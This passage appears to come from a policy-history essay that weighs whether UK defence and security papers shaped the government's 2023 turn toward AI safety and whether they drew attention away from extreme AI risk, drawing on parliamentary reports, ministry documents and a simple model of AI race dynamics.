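The agencies also contributed evidence. When Sunak introduced the October papers, he said they included an assessment by the intelligence services and called its publication highly unusual. GCHQ had been studying AI since before its ethics paper of February 2021, so some of its knowledge probably came from earlier work, though neither the paper nor the assessment shows how much.

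Participants' accounts give little support to the idea that the defence papers helped bring about the 2023 turn. In a speech just before the summit, Sunak quoted a statement by AI scientists and company leaders about "the risk of extinction from AI". In the UK government's later consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (the same title as the white paper), ministers credited reports by DSIT and the Government Office for Science with laying the groundwork for international agreement on assessing the science of AI safety. These accounts are evidence against the older papers' influence, but only weak evidence, because politicians usually prefer to cite their own recent work.

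### The institute and its change of name

The AI Safety Institute did security work from the beginning. Its researchers tested whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also studied harms to society and whether models could act on their own in ways that people might struggle to control. The government tasked the institute with minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

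The institute needed help from security officials to run the weapons tests. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester must know which steps are difficult and which details are already public. Much of that knowledge is secret. The institute would have needed specialists with access to it even if the Ministry of Defence had never written about AI.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, announced that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. Kyle wanted the institute to concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute was to set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science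 laboratory.

The timing suggests that the institute's new name was a later political choice more than a return to its roots. A different party was in power, nearly three years had passed since the Defence AI Strategy, and the announcement came a few days after a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive concern about AI safety. Ministers who wanted good relations with Washington had an obvious reason to prefer the word "security".

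Kyle also presented the partnership with the defence laboratory as new. If the institute had grown out of the Ministry's 2022 work, that relationship should have been close from the start.

The institute continued to work on loss of control under its new name. In July 2025 it announced an international fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. The institute therefore uses "security" more broadly than the Ministry did in the Defence AI Strategy, which dealt mainly with adversaries, unreliable equipment and escalation.

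In 2026 the institute remains a research body within DSIT. It tests leading models, sometimes before their release, and advises ministers on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and the strength of companies' safeguards. Companies give it access by agreement. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release, so its influence depends on how good its tests are and whether companies and ministers are willing to act on them.

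### Rival causes

Of the possible causes of the taskforce, ChatGPT has the strongest documentary support. In the passage of the Refresh that created the taskforce, the UK government cited the launch of ChatGPT and the announcement of Google's Bard as examples of what foundation models could do, then said it wanted Britain at the forefront of the technology. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only fifteen weeks earlier. In the white paper, the government added that large language models had developed "beyond expectations" in the previous four years.

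GPT-4 came too late to explain the taskforce, because OpenAI released it on 14 March, the day after the Refresh. GPT-4 is a better explanation for the change of emphasis that followed, because in April ministers could see that it passed professional exams and was much more capable than the chatbot they had read about in March.

The public letters also fit the later change better than they fit the original decision. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Reporters soon connected the letter with government policy. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentioned the April funding alongside the letter and wider fears for human civilisation.

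On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American organisation, published the statement that Sunak later quoted. The heads of the three laboratories all signed it, but Sunak had met them six days earlier, so the statement cannot have prompted that meeting. It did come a week before he announced the summit. By September the Center was also one of the taskforce's first research partners.

Sunak himself was a separate cause, although his influence is hard to isolate. He took a close interest in technology, and the taskforce reported directly to him and to the Technology Secretary, so he could change its direction without rewriting a strategy or passing a law. His choice of Hogarth suggests that he did not want the taskforce to concentrate on buying software for hospitals. In April 2023 Hogarth had published a long essay in the Financial Times calling for companies to slow the race towards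 what he called "God-like AI".

Among the older documents, the National AI Strategy is the strongest alternative explanation for the 2023 turn, because in the white paper ministers returned to its ideas about long-term risk. They proposed central teams for horizon scanning and risk assessment, and noted that some AI risks arise without any "deliberate action of bad actors". The Office for AI, which had led work on the strategy, had by then moved into DSIT.

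The civil strategy also has weaknesses as an explanation. Its main deadline for horizon scanning fell in 2022, yet the UK government was still proposing a horizon-scanning function in March 2023. This suggests that officials had been slow to carry out a good idea.

The older papers also cannot by themselves explain why ministers moved in May 2023 instead of the previous autumn. The papers stayed the same between January and June 2023, while government policy changed a great deal. By May, there were new models and new letters, and the people around Sunak had changed.

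The older papers could still have mattered as preparation. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis or political change opens a brief "policy window", when governments tend to adopt solutions that specialists have already worked out. On this view, ChatGPT would have prompted ministers to act, and they would have drawn on earlier work to decide what to do.

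The solutions chosen in 2023 came mostly from outside the security documents. The UK government modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The institute's main task was to have government researchers test companies' models, and the Ministry had proposed nothing like that in 2022. The summit was closer to the Ministry's thinking, since the Ministry had called for engagement with potential adversaries and Sunak invited China to Bletchley. But Sunak wanted to discuss the models that companies were building, and military AI was not on the agenda.

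### Researchers as a common cause

The Ministry of Defence and DSIT may both have written about existential risk because the same researchers advised them, rather than because the ministry's documents influenced DSIT.

There is good evidence that the security documents helped bring about the 2023 turn. Jess Whittlestone was the first author of the researchers' response to the Defence AI Strategy in June 2022. In the white paper, the UK government cited "Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development", a 2021 paper she wrote with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The title fairly describes what the institute later did.

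The white paper also cites evidence from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which had commented on drafts of the Defence AI Strategy. The citation comes in a discussion of whether officials could track powerful models by the computing power used to train them. On these subjects, ideas could pass from researchers to the civil departments without going through the Ministry of Defence.

The same organisations stayed involved through the spring. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a response to the white paper in which a researcher welcomed the sentence on existential risk and looked forward to advising the government on the new central teams. The think tank CLTR, in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), welcomed the government's recognition that foundation models might need different regulation. It also noted that concern about "societal-scale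 risks from AI" had grown since March, which supports the view that the main change came after the white paper.

In its *Response to the 'Integrated Review Refresh 2023'* (2023), the think tank CLTR asked the government to manage extreme risks through the "three lines" model. It had already recommended the model three times in 2022, to the Ministry of Defence in June, to a parliamentary inquiry in November and in its response to the government's resilience plan in December. That it had to ask a fourth time suggests that its access to government had not been enough to convince ministers.

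A common cause does not rule out some influence from the Ministry of Defence. Researchers who advised it may have gained experience of government and a reputation that helped them later. An official in DSIT might have taken existential risk more seriously on learning that the Ministry had consulted the same people. But the researchers had many other routes into government, including public consultations, parliamentary inquiries and the companies that Sunak met in May.

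### What would have happened without the papers

The fourth premise is easiest to judge by removing the papers one at a time.

It is hard to identify any decision between March and November 2023 that would have been different if the Ministry of Defence had published nothing about AI in 2022. OpenAI would still have released ChatGPT, ministers would still have wanted a British capability in foundation models, the scientists would have issued the same warnings, and Sunak would have had the same advisers. The white paper would have lacked a paragraph about separate military rules.

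More would have changed without the Integrated Review. There would have been no Refresh, so ministers would have had to announce the taskforce elsewhere, perhaps in the Budget two days later, when they promised about £900 million for computing power. "Sovereign capability" might have appealed less to a government that had not spent two years calling technology a source of national power. The Technology Secretary might not have had a permanent seat on the National Security Council. These differences would probably have affected the form of the taskforce more than the later concern with extreme risk.

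The Review may have made one unintended difference to safety, by helping the AI Safety Institute open sooner. Because ministers saw foundation models as strategically important, they created a well-funded body that answered to the Prime Minister, and he could redirect it within weeks when his priorities changed. Without that body, he would have had to find the money and create an institution before the summit, and the Institute might well have opened in 2024 instead of 2023.

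The most plausible argument that the security papers helped is that they sped up the response. This argument applies to the Integrated Review and hardly at all to the Defence AI Strategy. It also depends on a guess about how quickly Sunak could otherwise have found the money. The pandemic had shown that a determined Prime Minister could set up a taskforce in a few weeks.

Unpublished records could change this judgement. A briefing from early 2023 in which officials used the Ministry's phrase about existential risk to persuade Sunak would be strong evidence that the defence papers had influence. So would an account from Bew, Clifford or Black that traced the taskforce's safety work to those papers. Drafts of the Refresh could also show whether anyone proposed a sentence on existential risk from AI and, if so, who removed it.

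## Did the security documents draw attention away from risk?

Even if the security papers did little to bring about the 2023 turn, they may have influenced how officials spent their time. The rival claim is that, by presenting AI as a contest between states, the government drew attention toward capability and competition. The argument has four premises:

1. Officials gave advantage more weight than risk in the documents.
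2. Attention, money and expertise were scarce, so this emphasis displaced work on risk.
3. The Ministry of Defence did little about extreme risk in the years that followed.
4. Talk of a race makes unsafe development more likely.

The Ministry might have neglected extreme risk even if the document had been more balanced, because the subject was difficult or because nobody was responsible for it. The neglect therefore does not prove that the document drew attention away from risk. Talk of a race might still do harm by making developers less careful, even if no official dropped any safety work.

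### Advantage and risk in the text

The Defence AI Strategy mostly supports the claim about emphasis. Wallace complained in his foreword that people too often spoke of AI as a threat. None of the four immediate priorities in section 6.1 concerns extreme risk. The Ministry of Defence closed the strategy with six principles for senior leaders. One is that AI must be "the essential future technology for almost everything that we do", and none mentions safety.

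The Ministry also gave each part of defence five questions for judging whether it was "AI ready". The House of Commons Defence Committee reprinted them in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). They cover the future of the business, its culture and skills, its data, its computing power and its models. The closest to a safety question is whether the models are "fit for purpose". A commander could answer all five well without considering what would happen if a system failed in a crisis.

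A less noticed passage, in the section on safe and responsible military use, described the UK Ministry of Defence's "immediate challenge" as ensuring that ethical issues, questions of trust and related policies "do not impede" its development of AI. The ministry called that development "legitimate, responsible and ethical", so it was objecting to needless obstacles, not to ethics. But even in a section about safety, it treated delay as the most urgent problem.

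Other parts of the strategy did draw attention to risk. Its third immediate priority, embedding the "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" approach, included ordinary safety. The Ministry also told suppliers that defence might need a lower tolerance for failure than commercial customers do. Elsewhere it wanted a department "prepared to tolerate increased risk", but this referred to the risk that a project comes to nothing, as when a team abandons five of its six prototypes, rather than the risk of endangering people.

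The premise that the security documents drew attention away from risk is therefore true of extreme risk and only partly true of everyday safety. It concerns only the documents' wording, which cannot show where a department put its effort, because a department can write mostly about speed and still employ good safety engineers.

### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against describing AI development as a race. They thought the language could do damage even if nobody was racing, because fear of losing makes it harder to hold a slow, open discussion about how to use AI well. A real race would give developers a reason to neglect safety and governance, it might lead to conflict between states, and the winner might hold a dangerous amount of power. The two researchers suggested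 describing AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

The "missile gap" shows how claims about falling behind can go further than the facts support. In the 1960 American presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said the United States was behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers, far fewer than earlier forecasts. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

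Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already described the link between rivalry and carelessness mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In a simple version of their model, two teams compete to build a powerful AI system:

- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Safety slows a team down. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins.
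- A team values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The number *e*, or "enmity", measures how much the team would hate to lose.

Suppose one team leads by a capability gap *d*, and both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only by going below *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth nearly *s* − *d* to that team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore try to overtake if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level at or below *d*/*e*.

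With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2, the highest level of safety the leader can choose is 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 0.5, that level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.1 or less, the leader can be completely safe. The technology is the same in all three cases. A speech that persuades both teams that losing would be ruinous raises enmity, which makes disaster more likely.

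Some of the UK Ministry of Defence's language in the strategy fits this pattern. The ministry described a "strategic imperative" to excel at AI, to avoid falling increasingly behind allies and competitors, and called the spread of AI "irresistible". It also expected adversaries who accept high risks to use AI in ways that Britain would consider unsafe. A reader who believed all this would think that losing the competition over AI would be very damaging.

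But the Ministry also rejected a "race to the bottom", holding that states could compete on capability without lowering their standards. It wanted international systems to be able to enforce these standards. It encouraged other states to publish their own approaches to military AI, and was open to new ways of reporting or verifying what states do.

The model assumes that every gain in safety reduces speed, which makes it nearly impossible to achieve both. The Ministry disagreed, arguing that a responsible approach was also the best way to adopt AI quickly because it would give staff and suppliers confidence. This is plausible for most military equipment. An army that neglects testing harms itself, since a drone that crashes or fires on its own side gives it no advantage.

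The argument is less convincing for accidental escalation. A system that retaliates within a second may help its owner in nearly every encounter, but if it starts a war by mistake, both sides suffer. Competition is most likely to lower standards in cases like this, where the owner gains most of the benefit and bears only part of the harm.

It is reasonable to think that talk of a race draws attention away from risk, but much harder to show that the British documents did so. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee, the American and Chinese governments each spend more than four times as much on AI as the British government does, and private companies build the most capable models. A British strategy is unlikely to have changed how carefully those governments or companies worked. Within the Ministry of Defence, the written rules became stricter after 2022, as JSP 936 replaced general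 principles with compulsory ones.

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not treat the strategy as merely rhetoric about an AI race. In their response, he, Whittlestone and five colleagues welcomed the Ministry's promise to talk to potential adversaries. They believed Britain was well placed to lead such a dialogue.

### What became of the 2022 commitments

Two later documents show how far the Ministry of Defence had carried out its plans. The first is the Defence Committee's report of 10 January 2025, which followed an inquiry that a sub-committee had begun in the previous Parliament. The second is the Ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter that the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and four senior colleagues wrote to all staff on 10 June 2026.

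| Commitment in 2022 | Public record by June 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A Defence AI Centre | Open since April 2022, with limited influence over the rest of defence | Done |
| A formal response from every command within six months | A full strategy from the Army; an unpublished "roadmap" from the Navy; little known about the rest | Partly done |
| An implementation plan | In existence, according to a witness, but secret | Done, not published |
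| Cloud computing for Secret data by the end of 2022 | Deadline missed | Not done on time |
| An annual stocktake | No published results | Unknown |
| A refresh after two years, in June 2024 | No sign of one in December 2024; a new "strategic approach" promised in June 2026 | Not done on time |
| Considering extreme and existential risks | International pledges on nuclear weapons and military AI; no published study of loss of control | Partly done |

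The Defence AI Centre is the clearest success, although it had less authority than its remit suggested. Its head was a one-star officer (a commodore or brigadier), and the armed services had their own AI centres. Witnesses told the House of Commons Defence Committee that they did not know where the centre was based, or whether it had a building. The Committee recommended giving it premises. It also wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, to lead the forces' transformation, including the adoption of AI.

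The stocktake, a yearly review of progress, is harder to judge because the Ministry never promised to publish the results. The Committee did not mention a stocktake in its account of the strategy's progress, and it asked the Ministry for an update on every objective. The reviews may have taken place in private, but they did not help Parliament follow progress.

By the end of 2024 the refresh was six months late. Several companies had told the inquiry that the strategy needed one. Faculty AI, a British firm, said that advances in large language models had made some of the strategy's main assumptions "obsolete", and Palantir, an American software company, said that other armed forces were already using capabilities the Ministry had labelled AI Next. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, doubted that a new edition would help, because the field moved so quickly that any text would soon be out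 of date. That is a reasonable argument against detailed technical forecasts, but a refresh could also have made someone responsible for extreme risk, and that assignment would not have gone out of date.

The Ministry's silence about a commitment is stronger evidence of inaction when the work would have been hard to hide. War games about nuclear escalation would be secret, so the absence of a published one is weak evidence that none took place. A refresh had to reach commands and suppliers to be of any use, so it would have been hard to hide. Suppose a reader initially gives a 50% chance that the Ministry did a piece of work. If the Ministry would keep such work secret 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the reader's estimate only to about 44%. If it would keep the work secret 20% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

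The advisory panel on catastrophic risks that Whittlestone and colleagues proposed is closer to the second case. The Ministry agreed in 2024 to publish the membership and minutes of its ethics panel, so there would probably be some record of a similar body for extreme risks. Ministers did not mention one in their 2026 letter. But the Ministry never promised to create this panel, so failing to create it would not break a commitment.

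The Ministry's promise on nuclear weapons did lead to a joint commitment by Britain, France and the United States, made in the summer of 2022 for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three countries promised to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This goes further than the strategy's pledge of human political control because it also covers informing the decision.

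Britain also endorsed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI in November 2023. States that endorse it accept that they should be able to detect unintended behaviour in their systems and switch off any that show it. It is not binding, and neither Russia nor China endorsed it, but it does apply to malfunction and escalation, where the danger comes from a state's own equipment.

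There is much less record of work on loss of control. In December 2025, members of the ethics panel were still asking officials to recognise developments toward AGI in the next version of the Ministry's approach, which suggests that the Ministry had not published serious work on the subject. "Little was done" is therefore about right for loss of control, though secret studies may exist, but too strong for nuclear escalation.

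### What Parliament asked about

The House of Commons Defence Committee examined how well defence was developing and adopting AI. It accepted that military AI raised serious questions of safety and accountability, but left these to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems and did not invite evidence on them. It asked the Ministry of Defence to become "more comfortable with risk-taking", by which it meant experiments and quick purchases. It also recommended talks with NATO allies, Australia and the United States, which could include a shared approach to the ethical use of autonomous technology.

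The Lords committee had studied autonomous weapons, with some attention to nuclear command, and the Commons committee studied capacity and expertise. This division sensibly avoided duplicating work, but neither committee had the job of finding out whether the Ministry was considering existential risks as it had said it would.

Emma Lewell-Buck, who had chaired the sub-committee, told the Commons on 13 January that the new Labour government had signalled no major departure from the earlier documents (Hansard, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). The Committee had asked the Ministry to explain how military AI had developed since 2022, how its use had changed, and how the Ministry had adjusted its plans. It published the answer on 4 April (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). None of the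 three questions concerned extreme risk, so in this exchange the Committee did not press the Ministry to report on it.

### The Strategic Defence Review and the letter of 2026

On 2 June 2025, the government published the Strategic Defence Review, led by three outside reviewers. The House of Commons Defence Committee had noted that the review's terms of reference did not mention AI specifically, but AI was prominent in the final report. The reviewers recommended much more autonomy and AI in the conventional forces, a protected fund for defence AI investment, and a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons by 2027. Ministers accepted all 62 recommendations.

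The reviewers considered Russia the most pressing danger and wrote about AI mainly as a way to counter it. Their main recommendations on AI were about getting it into service. This focus was to be expected in a review of British defence three years into the war in Ukraine, where both armies were using AI to find targets, but it meant that the review did not correct the omission of 2022.

The letter of June 2026 is more revealing, because by then ministers had a very different view of the technology. The Ministry of Defence wrote that AI models had gone from basic tasks to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence", and that their capabilities were doubling every four months. Estimates of this kind are usually based on the length of task a model can complete, which is a narrower measure than general capability. The ministry also cited some predictions that, by the end of 2027, AI would finish in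 hours work that takes software engineers weeks.

From this the signatories drew one main conclusion, that defence must "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries". They had set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which would work on four areas:

- combining intelligence from many sources with a high degree of assurance
- helping forces to understand radio signals and other emissions where an enemy is jamming them
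- automating parts of military planning
- using swarms of uncrewed vehicles

They also wanted staff to move away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI" and promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, without giving a date.

Three of the letter's 22 actions deal at least partly with the dangers of AI itself. The Ministry of Defence would develop its legal and ethical framework, explore with the AI Security Institute how to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task", and assess how AI changes the risks and opportunities of deterrence. That assessment could cover accidental escalation. None of the 22 actions mentions extreme risk, existential risk or loss of control. The nuclear pledge is absent too, although the Chief of Defence Nuclear was one of the letter's five signatories.

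In 2022 officials could say that AGI was remote and that their job was to introduce image recognition and better logistics. By 2026 ministers could no longer say this, because they expected that within eighteen months a machine would do weeks of skilled work, and they wanted the most capable models on defence networks at every classification level. If their forecast was right, it was a reason both to hurry and to ask whether people could keep such systems under control, but the ministers wrote only about the need to hurry.

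A short letter meant to change staff habits can't be expected to cover every danger, and the Ministry may say more in the promised strategic approach. The letter does, however, cover line managers' objectives and reward schemes.

The letter supports the claim that the Ministry cared more about advantage than about extreme risk, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the 2022 documents. A different party was in power by then, and the letter's main argument was based on Ukraine and the speed of technical progress, so ministers could have written nearly the same text without having read the Defence AI Strategy.

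### Did work on advantage displace work on risk?

Defenders of the Ministry can reply that its job is to secure military advantage. According to Computer Weekly, the government told the Lords in early 2024 that military capability was its priority. An army that falls behind also exposes its country to an adversary with better AI, and a ministry that reduces this danger is addressing one kind of risk.

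The Ministry's main purpose is to deter and fight, which explains the emphasis but does not justify leaving the other risks alone. It still employs safety regulators, accident investigators and people who prevent nuclear warheads from going off by mistake. Some of the dangers it named in 2022 also arise only from armed forces, so no other department was likely to deal with them.

Civil departments were working on risk at the same time, but this only partly answers the concern that the security documents drew attention away from it. By the end of 2023 the AI Safety Institute had far more expertise on loss of control than the Ministry of Defence could easily have assembled, so it made sense for defence to borrow this knowledge, as ministers proposed to do in 2026. But the institute was set up to study the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody asked it to work out how two navies' automated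 defences might react to each other, and military AI was not on the agenda at the Bletchley summit.

A third reply is that if the pursuit of advantage had absorbed the Ministry's effort, one would expect it to have gained considerable advantage, yet it had difficulty putting AI to use. Witnesses told the House of Commons Defence Committee that few applications of AI had got beyond small experiments, and the Adam Smith Institute, a think tank, contrasted the many speeches about AI with the very small number of contracts. The Committee called this a "say-do gap". At a hearing on 19 March 2024, Cartlidge, then the procurement minister, was asked whether defence was at the highest level of preparedness for AI. He said that it was not and that he would like to go "a lot further", as recorded in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024).

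The Ministry may have put a lot of effort into AI despite its poor results, because a badly run programme can still use a great deal of time and money. According to one estimate given to the Committee, Britain invests twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany do. Slow adoption can also increase the pressure for speed. Parliament criticised the Ministry in 2025 for moving too slowly, and ministers responded in 2026 with a taskforce for rapid delivery, but nobody in Parliament applied similar pressure over extreme risk.

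Ordinary safety work is a better test, because it should also have suffered if the pursuit of advantage had drawn attention away from risk in general. Instead, the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936 and had every major defence organisation appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. The Ministry later published a report on these officers' progress and described their work as "the start of a journey". Progress was slow, but no slower than progress on adoption.

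Displacement is the weakest of the four premises. It requires resources to have been scarce, which is more plausible for some resources than for others. Money was not scarce. The government had set aside at least £6.6 billion for defence research and development over four years, or about £1.65 billion a year. Ten specialists in extreme risk, at an assumed cost of £100,000 each, would have taken £1 million of this, or about 0.06%, so the Ministry could have paid for them without giving up any drone trials.

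Expertise was scarcer, but adopting AI and studying its extreme risks mostly require different people. Whittlestone and colleagues treated the skills for building AI and the skills for using it safely as separate needs, and thought the strategy covered the second less. A data engineer who cleans up an army's maintenance records would not otherwise be studying nuclear escalation. The two kinds of work compete directly only for the few people who understand both advanced AI and military strategy.

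No one has produced a case of displacement, such as a team that the Ministry moved from risk to adoption, or a study that it cancelled to pay for something faster. A simpler explanation fits the record better. Work got done when a named person or office was responsible for it, as with the Defence AI Centre and the officers for responsible AI. Work that depended on the whole department's goodwill moved slowly, whether it concerned advantage or risk, and no one was responsible for extreme risk.

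The premise is more plausible if the scarce resource is the attention of a few senior people. The second permanent secretary was jointly responsible for the strategy and its stocktake, and also had to deal with the annual assurance statements and the riskiest projects. A holder of the same post had chaired the ethics panel, which did not meet between February and December 2025. During that period the government completed the Strategic Defence Review and began to carry it out. The review may have displaced the panel's meetings, or the gap may have had an unrelated cause, such as a reorganisation or a change of staff.
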